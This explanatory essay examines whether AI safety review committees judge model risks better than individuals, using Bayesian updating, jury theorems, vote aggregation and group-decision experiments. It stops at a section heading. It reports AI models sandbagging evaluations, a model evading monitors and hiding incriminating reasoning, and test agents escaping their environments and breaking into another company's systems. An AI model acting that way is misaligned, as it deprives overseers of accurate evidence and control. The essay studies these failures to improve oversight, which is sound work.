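# Do safety review committees judge the risks of AI models better than individuals?

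## What a safety review committee decides, and what judging better would mean

A safety review committee at an AI company examines evidence about the dangers of a new model before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. "Review body" is a broader term for any group that does this, whether it advises or decides. The committee's work matters most when a model is ready or nearly ready, the evidence on its dangers is mixed, and someone has to decide whether to release, restrict or delay it. The stakes can be very high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the maker of ChatGPT uses to assess its models, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

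OpenAI faced such a decision in the summer of 2026 over its model Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its cybersecurity scale. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why OpenAI thought its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, initially reserving the most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026),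 OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own defenses. A review body can be too cautious as well as too permissive, so a more cautious one is not automatically a better judge.

The evidence in such cases comes from several sources, and each leaves gaps. Capability tests give a model tasks that require a dangerous skill. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Tests can also underestimate a model. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, acknowledged in an October 2024 entry in its public log of safety policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability,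 such as prompting it to reason step by step. A model may also "sandbag", or perform worse in tests than it would in real use. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model or its safeguards for dangerous behavior, comes closer to real conditions. In an expert-led assessment, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. A success like that is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but a red team that finds nothing may have run out of time or ideas.

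Monitoring logs record what a model did and often the reasoning it wrote along the way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to. The drop in flags could mean better behavior, a weaker monitor or both. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a wider decline in several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior. Incidents are real events, but they are few and often happen under unusual conditions. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts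 at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents from their test environments within three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. In one of them, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so reviewers had to decide how much they could infer from the episode about a different model behind different safeguards.

No single person produces all this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, includes outside tests by the AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research, and its chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71. So some findings are likely to be shared evidence, which every member of a review body has before the meeting, and others private evidence, which only one or a few members have.

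At the leading companies, groups mostly advise, and one or two people make the decision. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the assessment, then the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. So the practical question is often whether one person judges better with a committee's advice or without it.

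### How far a finding should move a judgment

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a new finding should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10 percent that a model is dangerous is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. Suppose dangerous models solve a set of attack tasks 80 percent of the time and harmless models solve it 20 percent of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A reviewer who started at odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous should move to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent.

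A failure on the same tasks has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, and should lower the reviewer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 3 percent. But if half of the dangerous models that could solve the tasks sandbag by failing on purpose, 60 percent of dangerous models fail, compared with 80 percent of harmless ones. The ratio is then three quarters, and the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. Contamination similarly weakens the evidence from alarming results. If a model has memorized the answers, a perfect score is about as likely whether or not it could attack a new target, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

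Likelihood ratios from several findings can be multiplied if the findings are independent given the model's true state. Starting from a probability of 10 percent, two independent successes with a ratio of 4 each bring the odds to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. But if the second success came from another team rerunning the same tasks, it was predictable from the first and adds almost no evidence. A committee that counts both in full will reach 64 percent when the evidence supports little more than 31 percent.

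### Four yardsticks

Whether a group judges better than an individual depends on which individual is meant. Researchers compare groups with four standards. The first is the average member, measured by the typical accuracy of the group's members when each judges alone. The second is the best member, the most accurate of them. The third is the statistical group, which is the average or majority of independent judgments by people who never talk to each other. The fourth is an ideal reasoner who has all the members' evidence and combines it by Bayes' rule.

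The statistical group can be more accurate than its average member, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one person puts a risk at 20 percent, another puts it at 60 percent, and the right figure is 40 percent. Each person misses by 20 percentage points, so the average member does too, but the average of their two answers is exactly right.

An invented case shows how much the standards can differ. Three reviewers each start with a 10 percent probability that a model is dangerous. Each has one private finding that suggests danger, and the findings are independent, with likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 6. The company restricts a model when the probability of danger is above 10 percent and delays it when the probability is above 50 percent. The reviewers meet and settle on 35 percent for a model that is actually dangerous.

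| Who judges | Probability of danger | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the weakest finding | 18% | Restrict |
| Reviewer with the middle finding | 25% | Restrict |
| Reviewer with the strongest finding (best member) | 40% | Restrict |
| Statistical group (average of the three) | 28% | Restrict |
| Committee after its meeting | 35% | Restrict |
| Ideal reasoner with all three findings | 80% | Delay |

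The committee came closer to the truth than its average member did, and closer than the statistical group. A researcher who used either standard would report a success. By the standard of the ideal reasoner the committee failed badly, because its members had the evidence for 80 percent in the room and the company released a dangerous model. (In a single case the ideal reasoner can be unlucky and end up further from the truth than a careless guesser. Over many cases it does best.)

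The meaning of a favorable result therefore depends on the standard used. Laughlin (2011) writes in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* that experiments have established that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals. That would support using a committee if the executive is about as good a judge as its members. An executive who is the best judge in the company needs to know whether groups beat their best member, which is a harder standard. But people often learn who the best member was only afterward, if at all, so a company that wants to rely on one excellent judge first has to find that person. Comparing the committee with an ideal reasoner shows how much accuracy a better procedure could still gain from evidence the company already has.

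### Questions with and without a demonstrable answer

Laughlin's book concentrates on problems with demonstrably correct solutions, such as equations. Psychologists call these intellective tasks and contrast them with judgmental tasks, which rest on opinion or taste, such as choosing the best design for a poster. Many questions fall between the two. In a 1977 experiment described in a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, Einhorn, Hogarth and Klempner asked groups to imagine they were astronauts stranded on the moon and to choose which equipment to carry back to base. No calculation can show whether a rope is worth more than a knife, so experts on living in space graded the answers.

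Whether an answer is demonstrable depends partly on the group's members. They need a common system of reasoning, such as arithmetic for a sum, and enough information to reach the answer. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognize the right answer when they hear it, and the member who has it must have the skill, time and motive to explain it. One correct member can persuade the whole group when all these conditions hold, but may fail to persuade a confident majority when they don't.

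Judging a model's risk combines both kinds of task. Astra's attack on the browser escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area where a browser runs untrusted code, and executed commands on the host computer. Checking that is an intellective task, because a skeptical reviewer could ask to see the attack run again. But OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and reasonable people can differ on how many that is. They can differ more widely on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is the company's test for release. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the catastrophic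 risks from its models, whether the benefits justify those risks. Test results alone cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how one values the benefits and the harms.

Companies can try to make more of the question one whose answer can be shown to be correct. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, makes reviewers spell out the steps between a test result and a conclusion so that others can check them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes such arguments as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

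Researchers also can't check whether a committee judged a model's risks correctly, or at least not soon. If a company restricts a model, nobody learns what an open release would have done. If it releases a model with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that none follows and the decision looks sound. Researchers could turn to outside experts for the moon exercise, but when a model is unlike any before it, the people best qualified to grade the committee may be its own members. Much of the evidence on whether groups judge better therefore has to come from laboratory tasks and other fields, where researchers can find out who was right.

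### How a group can fail

A group can fall short of the ideal reasoner because its members do not pool their evidence. In the invented case above, suppose the reviewer with the strongest finding never mentions it, perhaps because the conversation stays on a benchmark everyone has read about. Even if the others combine their findings perfectly, they reach 40 percent instead of 80. The extreme version is a hidden profile, in which the shared evidence favors the wrong answer and members can find the right one only by pooling their private evidence.

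Averaging reviewers' judgments works well when some guess too high and others too low, but it does not help when they share the same errors. If all the reviewers trust the same contaminated test, or all learned to think about the risk from the same few colleagues, they will tend to err in the same direction, and adding another reviewer with the same background will help little. Although their agreement can seem like strong evidence to them, it is weak evidence that they are right.

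Discussion can also move people's views further than the evidence warrants. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, listed social pressure as a liability of groups because people who want to be good members keep their disagreements to themselves, and people mistake reaching agreement for finding the right answer. Committee members who already lean toward release may become more certain after hearing that the others do too, even though nobody has presented a new fact.

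From outside, this last failure can be hard to tell from success, because a committee that pooled its evidence perfectly would also end with a more extreme view than any member started with. The ideal reasoner's estimate in the table is 80 percent, twice that of the most worried reviewer, because three separate findings together justify more alarm than any one of them. To know whether a committee's shift was justified, someone has to check what the members told each other, especially whether they shared their findings or only their conclusions.

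## What theory predicts when several people judge one risk

The oldest mathematical argument for committees is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies to majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that voters are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Adding voters then makes the majority more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, and a large enough group is almost never wrong. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows, so a single person would judge better than a larger group.

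Even a small group can be much more accurate than its members. If five independent reviewers vote on whether a model is dangerous, and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. That rises to 92 percent with 11 reviewers and 98 percent with 25. But if each reviewer is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right just 32 percent of the time.

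Real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated", and in *Jury Theorems* (2016) they argue that the two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, illustrates the problem. Suppose a model sandbags in one case out of five, and each reviewer is right 40 percent of the time in those cases and about 78 percent of the time in the others. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but the reviewers now tend to be wrong in the same cases. A majority of five is therefore right 80 percent of the time, instead of the 84 percent it would reach if their mistakes were independent. A majority of a thousand is also right only 80 percent of the time, because it is nearly always wrong when the model sandbags and nearly always right otherwise. Dietrich and Spiekermann's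 2012 paper proves a more modest theorem, with premises they consider easier to defend, in which large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

### How many judges a committee really has

A simple formula shows how much shared mistakes cost. If n judges make errors of similar size, and r is the average correlation between any two judges' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then:

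effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by n. Averaging correlated estimates divides it only by the effective number. Seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 7/4, or 1.75, independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges could not count as more than two, because the effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for estimates with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. For majority votes, the formula is useful only as a guide.

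Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine AI models from seven developers, none newer than 2025. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72 percent of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. The best single model did as well as the panel on this set of items and better on two other sets. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

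Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent the correlation, since the three most correlated pairs each came from two different developers. People did better in Kohli's estimates, where ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones. But those annotators were anonymous, not colleagues who had read the same reports. For a panel like Kohli's, reducing the correlation helps more than adding members. Halving the correlation would raise the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 3.5, while adding any number of similar judges would raise it to at most 2.6.

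### Four reviewers who all say 10 percent

A reviewer's probability estimate conveys more than a vote, which shows only which side the reviewer is on. But a set of estimates can still leave out most of what the committee knows.

Suppose four reviewers start with a 10 percent probability that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. All four have read the same benchmark result, which is reassuring and has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Each also has one private finding that points toward danger, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the four findings are independent. Each reviewer multiplies 1/9 by 1/3 and by 3, gets back to 1/9, and reports 10 percent. Their average is 10 percent too, and nobody disagrees. But the evidence they hold between them gives

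1/9 × 1/3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

or odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent. So the group should end up far more alarmed than any of its members was.

Multiplying the members' conclusions instead of averaging them also fails. Each reviewer's evidence has a combined ratio of 1/3 × 3, or 1, so multiplying the four ratios leaves the group at 10 percent. This method counts the benchmark four times, once for each person who read it, which cancels all four private findings.

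A careful reviewer could work this out from the numbers alone. The benchmark by itself should have lowered everyone's estimate to odds of 1 to 27, or about 4 percent, so a colleague who says 10 percent must have other evidence of risk. But this inference works only if the reviewer knows exactly what the colleague has read. If the four "private" findings are really one red-team result that each reviewer heard about separately, the right answer is 10 percent after all. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only if they know the reasons behind each estimate.

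Exchanging estimates until everyone agrees does not reliably help either. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree if both reason perfectly, and Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they quickly come close to agreement by exchanging estimates. However, they may agree on a poor answer. Suppose one of two keys opens a lock, and a model has one of the keys. One reviewer knows which key fits, and another knows which key the model has. Each gives a 50 percent chance that the model can open the lock, so they agree at once and learn nothing from exchanging estimates. If they told each other what they knew, they would know whether the model can open the lock.

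### When to average and when to go further

An executive often receives several probabilities and has to combine them into one. The obvious method is to average them. The main alternative is to average their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability. Suppose one reviewer says 2 percent and another says 50. Averaging the probabilities gives 26 percent. The reviewers' odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1, and averaging the log-odds gives odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5 percent. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to confident answers, those near 0 or 100 percent.

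Averaging log-odds also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both reviewers learn of an alarming incident with a likelihood ratio of 7. With log-odds, the group reaches 50 percent whether it combines the two views before or after updating on the incident. With plain averaging, it reaches 71 percent if it combines them before updating and 50 percent if it combines them afterward. Plain averaging has a different advantage when there are more than two possible states of the world. It is then the only rule under which the group's probability for each event depends solely on its members' probabilities for that event, and under which the group adopts any view its members all share. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that plain averaging can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to reflect the evidence. They recommend averaging log-odds when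 members have the same information, and multiplying probabilities when their information is private.

Plain averaging of probabilities is exactly right given the evidence in at least one case. Suppose the reviewers disagree only about whether a test was contaminated. The risk is 50 percent if it was and 2 percent if it wasn't, and the executive thinks the two are equally likely. Then the risk is 26 percent, and averaging log-odds would understate it. Plain averaging also protects against one overconfident member. If four reviewers say 50 percent and the fifth gives odds of 1 to 100,000, averaging the probabilities gives 40 percent, while averaging the log-odds gives 9 percent.

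Neither kind of average can fall outside the range of the members' answers, so neither can turn four answers of 10 into 75. Forecasting researchers often correct for this by "extremizing", which *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes as shifting an average closer to its nearest extreme. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that Satopää and colleagues did this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor fitted to the data. On real forecasts, their method did better than both the mean and the median on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes.

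The method can go badly wrong when a committee starts from a low probability. For the four reviewers the nearest extreme is zero, so extremizing would lower their 10 percent when it ought to rise to 75. The right adjustment depends on which way each person's private evidence moved them. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) builds the starting probability into the combined forecast. That starting probability can change the result a great deal. Suppose five forecasters with independent private evidence all say 60 percent. If they started at 50 percent, the pooled evidence supports 88 percent. If they started at 60, their evidence moved none of them and the answer is still 60. If they started at 80, all five found reasons for doubt, and the answer is about 3 percent.

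How far to extremize an average also depends on how much evidence members have already shared. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, often needs little or no extremizing, because their forecasts already use almost all the available information. If a committee had shared its findings thoroughly, an executive who extremized its conclusion would count those findings twice.

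### How many objections should stop a release

The review body or the executive must also decide how to act on these judgments. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models and misses 30 percent of dangerous ones. The number of flags required to stop a release then strongly affects how many harmless models are blocked and how many dangerous ones are released.

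| Rule for stopping a release | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five (single veto) | 41% | 0.2% |
| Any two of five | 8% | 3% |
| Three of five (majority) | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% |

If any one reviewer can veto a release, the committee stops nearly every dangerous model but also stops two in five harmless ones. If stopping a model takes a majority, the committee almost never stops a harmless model but releases about one in six dangerous ones. Requiring two alarms releases fewer dangerous models and stops fewer harmless ones than letting one reviewer decide alone. The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to release one than to stop a harmless one. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, the majority rule is best when releasing a dangerous model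 is less than about 5 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The two-alarm rule is best from there up to about 104 times, and the single veto is best beyond that. For a model that could kill thousands of people, a company could reasonably put the ratio above 104.

But the veto's low miss rate depends almost entirely on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose 10 percent of dangerous models sandbag so well that no reviewer can see the danger, while each reviewer's overall miss rate stays at 30 percent. The veto then misses 10 percent of dangerous models, about 40 times as many as before, while the majority rule's miss rate rises only from 16 to 17 percent. A company that gives each of five similar reviewers a veto may have far less protection than it thinks.

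Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyzed the opposite arrangement, in which any one person can go ahead with a project alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Even if everyone is well-meaning and unbiased, the most optimistic person decides, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic. In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. Several AI companies that could each release a similarly dangerous model would be in this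 position, however good their own committees were.

A veto creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. In their calculations, a majority vote among five people comes close to the best possible result. This supports majority rule on AI risk less than it seems to, because the calculations assume that estimates have the same typical error regardless of the stakes. Under that assumption, almost no one would mistake a disastrous project for a good one. But a dangerous AI model could mislead every reviewer by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests.

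People can also correct for the curse themselves. Someone who knows that three others could act alone should go ahead only if the project looks clearly good, not just slightly better than nothing. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse affects people who fail to make this adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people can avoid it, but doubt that people can do so in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to discouraging people from acting alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues' original paper concedes that history may not support its advice. One of the original paper's examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone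 dissenters better than their failures.

### When reviewers vote against their own evidence

A reviewer with a veto can make a similar adjustment, although the table assumes that reviewers always vote according to what they found. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that need a unanimous vote to convict, and in which each juror considers when their own vote matters. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably all seen evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence may reasonably decide that the others are right and vote to convict too.

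The same reasoning applies when a release needs the approval of all five reviewers. With the error rates above, a reviewer is 7 times as likely to find something alarming if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. A reviewer who starts with a 10 percent probability of danger and finds something alarming should therefore raise it to 44 percent. But this reviewer's objection changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If they vote honestly, each approval is a third as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, so four approvals lower the probability of danger to about 1 percent. A reviewer who thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as stopping a harmless one should then approve the release.

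If everyone did this, approvals would carry no information and objecting would make sense again. In equilibrium, where no reviewer can do better by changing strategy alone, each one suppresses an alarm about a quarter of the time. The single-veto rule then misses 2.2 percent of dangerous models instead of 0.2 percent, and still stops a third of harmless ones. Honest voting remains the best strategy if releasing a dangerous model is more than 104 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The single veto also becomes the best rule at that ratio, so strategic voting becomes a problem when a company chooses a veto that its reviewers think is too strict for the stakes.

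Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three or six people who faced a problem like a jury's. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many participants voted to convict even though their private evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But unanimous groups made fewer wrongful convictions than majority groups, which contradicts the theory. Participants in such experiments usually know exactly how reliable their evidence is, which members of a review body never know. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, therefore ran an experiment without stating any odds and found that people still voted strategically.

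Discussion before the vote removes much of the problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends the unanimity rule by adding communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the model, as in real juries. Reviewers who have told each other what they found no longer need to guess it from the votes. If they also agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be, they will all want the same decision, and the voting rule hardly matters. If they disagree, a reviewer who cares most about avoiding delay has a reason to play down an alarming finding, and one who cares most about safety has a reason to exaggerate it.

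### When reviewers speak in turn

Discussion can also lose information when people announce their verdicts one after another. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. If the first two reviewers say "safe", a third with evidence of danger has one finding against two and also says "safe". Later reviewers have only the same two informative verdicts to weigh against their own evidence, so they say "safe" too. Economists call this an information cascade. It can happen even when nobody is careless or afraid to dissent, because each person is giving the answer most likely to be correct.

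If the first two speakers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next two. A long line of reviewers ends up right about 84 percent of the time, however many there are, while 25 people voting independently would be right 98 percent of the time. The loss is small for a committee of five, which is right 82 percent of the time when its members speak in turn and 84 percent when they vote independently. The greater danger is that an executive will mistake five verdicts of "safe" for independent ones. Five independent verdicts would justify 99 percent confidence that the model is safe, but in a cascade only the first two provide any evidence, and they justify 84 percent. A cascade can end as soon as one reviewer describes a finding instead of giving only a verdict, because the others can then weigh evidence they would not otherwise have heard.

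## Experiments on updating from evidence: groups against individuals

The calculations so far mostly assume that reviewers draw the right conclusion from the evidence they have. People often fail at this even when they know all the relevant probabilities. Committee members could catch each other's mistakes. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving the same problems to individuals and to small groups, usually of students. Most of the problems have a known right answer, so the researchers can count errors.

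### A card game with a right answer

In *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2007) used a computer game with two sets of face-down cards. The computer picked one of two equally likely states, Up or Down, and kept it hidden.

| Hidden state | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| Down | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |

In the main version, players first turned over a card from the left side, which earned them nothing. The computer then put the card back, shuffled, and announced which color would pay. Players drew a second card from whichever side they liked and earned 30 cents if it had the paying color.

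Suppose black pays and the first card was black. A black card is twice as likely under Up as under Down, so by Bayes' rule the probability of Up rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The right side now pays with probability 2/3, or 6/9. The left side pays with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, so the player should switch to the right. If the first card was white, the probability of Up falls to 1/3. The left side then pays with probability 4/9 and the right side with only 3/9, so the player should stay. The player should therefore leave the left side after a good card and stay after a bad one, which goes against most people's instincts.

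The better side has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, which means it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. Because this game has only one prize, the dominant side is the one with the better chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose that side, however cautious or daring they are. Charness and colleagues could therefore treat a wrong choice as a mistake instead of a matter of taste.

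They also tried two simpler versions. In one, they told players that the probability of Up was 2/3, so nobody had to infer it from a card. In the other, players simply chose between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of winning $2. The table shows how often people made the wrong choice.

| Version | Alone | Pairs | Trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the state from a card | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Probability of Up given as 2/3 | 30.2% | 23.0% | – |
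| Plain choice between 5/9 and 6/9 | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

In the main version, the difference between individuals and pairs could easily be due to chance, but the improvement in trios was large and statistically clear. That result comes from only 21 trios. Most of them did better than the average, and the median trio made one mistake in 30 rounds.

Trios also did better than they would have by voting alone. If three people with the individuals' error rates had voted without talking, the majority would have been wrong about 22 percent of the time. If anyone who saw the right answer had always persuaded the other two, trios would have been wrong about 4 percent of the time. The trios were actually wrong 9 percent of the time, so discussion helped a good deal, although some correct members probably failed to convince their partners.

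Two features of the game limit how far its results apply to a review committee. First, it tests only whether players update in the right direction. The right side is the better choice whenever Up is more likely than not, so a player who put the probability of Up at 51 percent would make the same correct choice as one who put it at 99 percent. A committee that restricts models above one probability of danger and delays them above another also has to get the size of the update right. Second, players had no stake in the first card. When Charness and colleagues paid for that card too, individuals made the wrong choice 39 percent of the time, perhaps because winning made them want to stay and losing made them want to switch. The researchers did not try this version with groups, so the study doesn't show whether discussion helps people who hope for a particular result, as staff reviewing their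 own company's model might.

### The Linda problem

The same three economists later tested groups on a puzzle about Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. People must say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But 85 percent of people chose it when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman posed the question in 1983. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. A reviewer could make it by judging a detailed story, in which someone steals a password and a model then helps terrorists, to be more probable than the model helping terrorists at all.

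In Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, 361 students answered the question alone or after talking with one or two others. Everyone marked their own answer, and group members did not have to agree. Some received $4 if they were right, while others received $2 whatever they answered. The table shows the share who were wrong.

| Payment | Alone | In pairs | In trios |
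|---|---|---|---|
| $2 for any answer | 58% | 48% | 26% |
| $4 for the right answer | 33% | 13% | 10% |

Discussion and payment both reduced errors. The researchers also told the students in the second row that a correct answer existed, so the money may not explain the whole difference between the rows. Some people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and discussion may have corrected that reading more than it corrected their reasoning.

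The answer seems easy to explain once someone has seen it, yet a correct member did not always persuade the others. In three of the 29 trios, one person answered correctly and the other two stayed wrong, but no trio ended with two members correct and one wrong. The numbers are small, but Charness and colleagues suggest that a correct member may need to persuade one other member before the third agrees, possibly without being convinced.

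### What talking adds to voting

Groups can decide differently from individuals because members change each other's minds or just because the group counts votes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated these effects in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*. They recruited 156 students in Rotterdam, in groups of three, to make choices in three rounds. In the first and last rounds, everyone chose alone. In the middle round, some trios discussed the choices and decided by majority, others discussed them and had to agree unanimously, and a control group kept working alone. They also calculated what a majority vote based on the first-round choices alone would have produced.

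One type of problem had a right answer that was hard to see. In an example, both lotteries paid nothing 60 percent of the time, and otherwise paid as follows:

| | Chance of each prize |
|---|---|
| Lottery A | 20% for €35, 5% for €30, 15% for €5 |
| Lottery B | 25% for €35, 10% for €10, 5% for €5 |

Lottery B dominates lottery A because it is the same lottery with some prizes raised. The €30 prize becomes €35, and some of the €5 prizes become €10. A looks attractive because it has two large prizes, but anyone who notices that B dominates it can prove this to the others.

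Students who would later decide by majority chose the better lottery 43 percent of the time in the first round, and a silent vote on their choices would have been right 42 percent of the time. After they talked, their groups were right 64 percent of the time. For the trios that had to be unanimous, the corresponding figures were 32, 22 and 49 percent. Voting alone did not help because most individuals were wrong, and Condorcet's theorem predicts that majorities do worse than individuals in that case. Practice explains part of the improvement, since the control group also rose from 43 to 49 percent. But people also learned by talking, and they kept nearly all of the improvement when they chose alone again.

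In nearly 40 percent of the groups, someone argued during the discussion that one lottery was better because it dominated the other. Those groups improved strongly, while the rest did no better than the control group. However, Baillon and colleagues did not randomly assign groups to hear the argument, and in the majority-rule trios, the people who heard it had already chosen better in the first round. Some of the difference may therefore be because those groups had abler members.

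Other problems in the experiment had no provably right answer. In one, people chose between a sure €18 and a chance of €24.50, and separately between the same prizes with both chances divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies that reducing both chances by the same proportion should not reverse anyone's preference. But many people choose the safer option in the first case and the riskier one in the second. They can reasonably reply that they value certainty, and someone who disagrees has no decisive argument against that.

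Discussion changed little here, but counting votes made groups less consistent. Among the students in the unanimity trios, the reversal appeared in 45 percent of individual choice pairs and 59 percent of group choice pairs. Had the groups voted without discussion, their figure would have been 63 percent. Baillon and colleagues show how this can happen by supposing that 30 percent of people always choose the safe option, 30 percent always choose the risky one, and 40 percent choose safe first and risky second. Most people are then consistent, but if random groups of three decide each choice by majority vote, 57 percent of the groups are inconsistent. A review body that votes on one model in March and another in June could also apply inconsistent standards, even if most of its members do not.

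The results suggest that discussion should help a review body most with questions whose answers someone can demonstrate, such as whether two test results are independent. They give less reason to expect discussion to improve judgments about how much risk is acceptable.

### When groups shrink a bias and when they enlarge it

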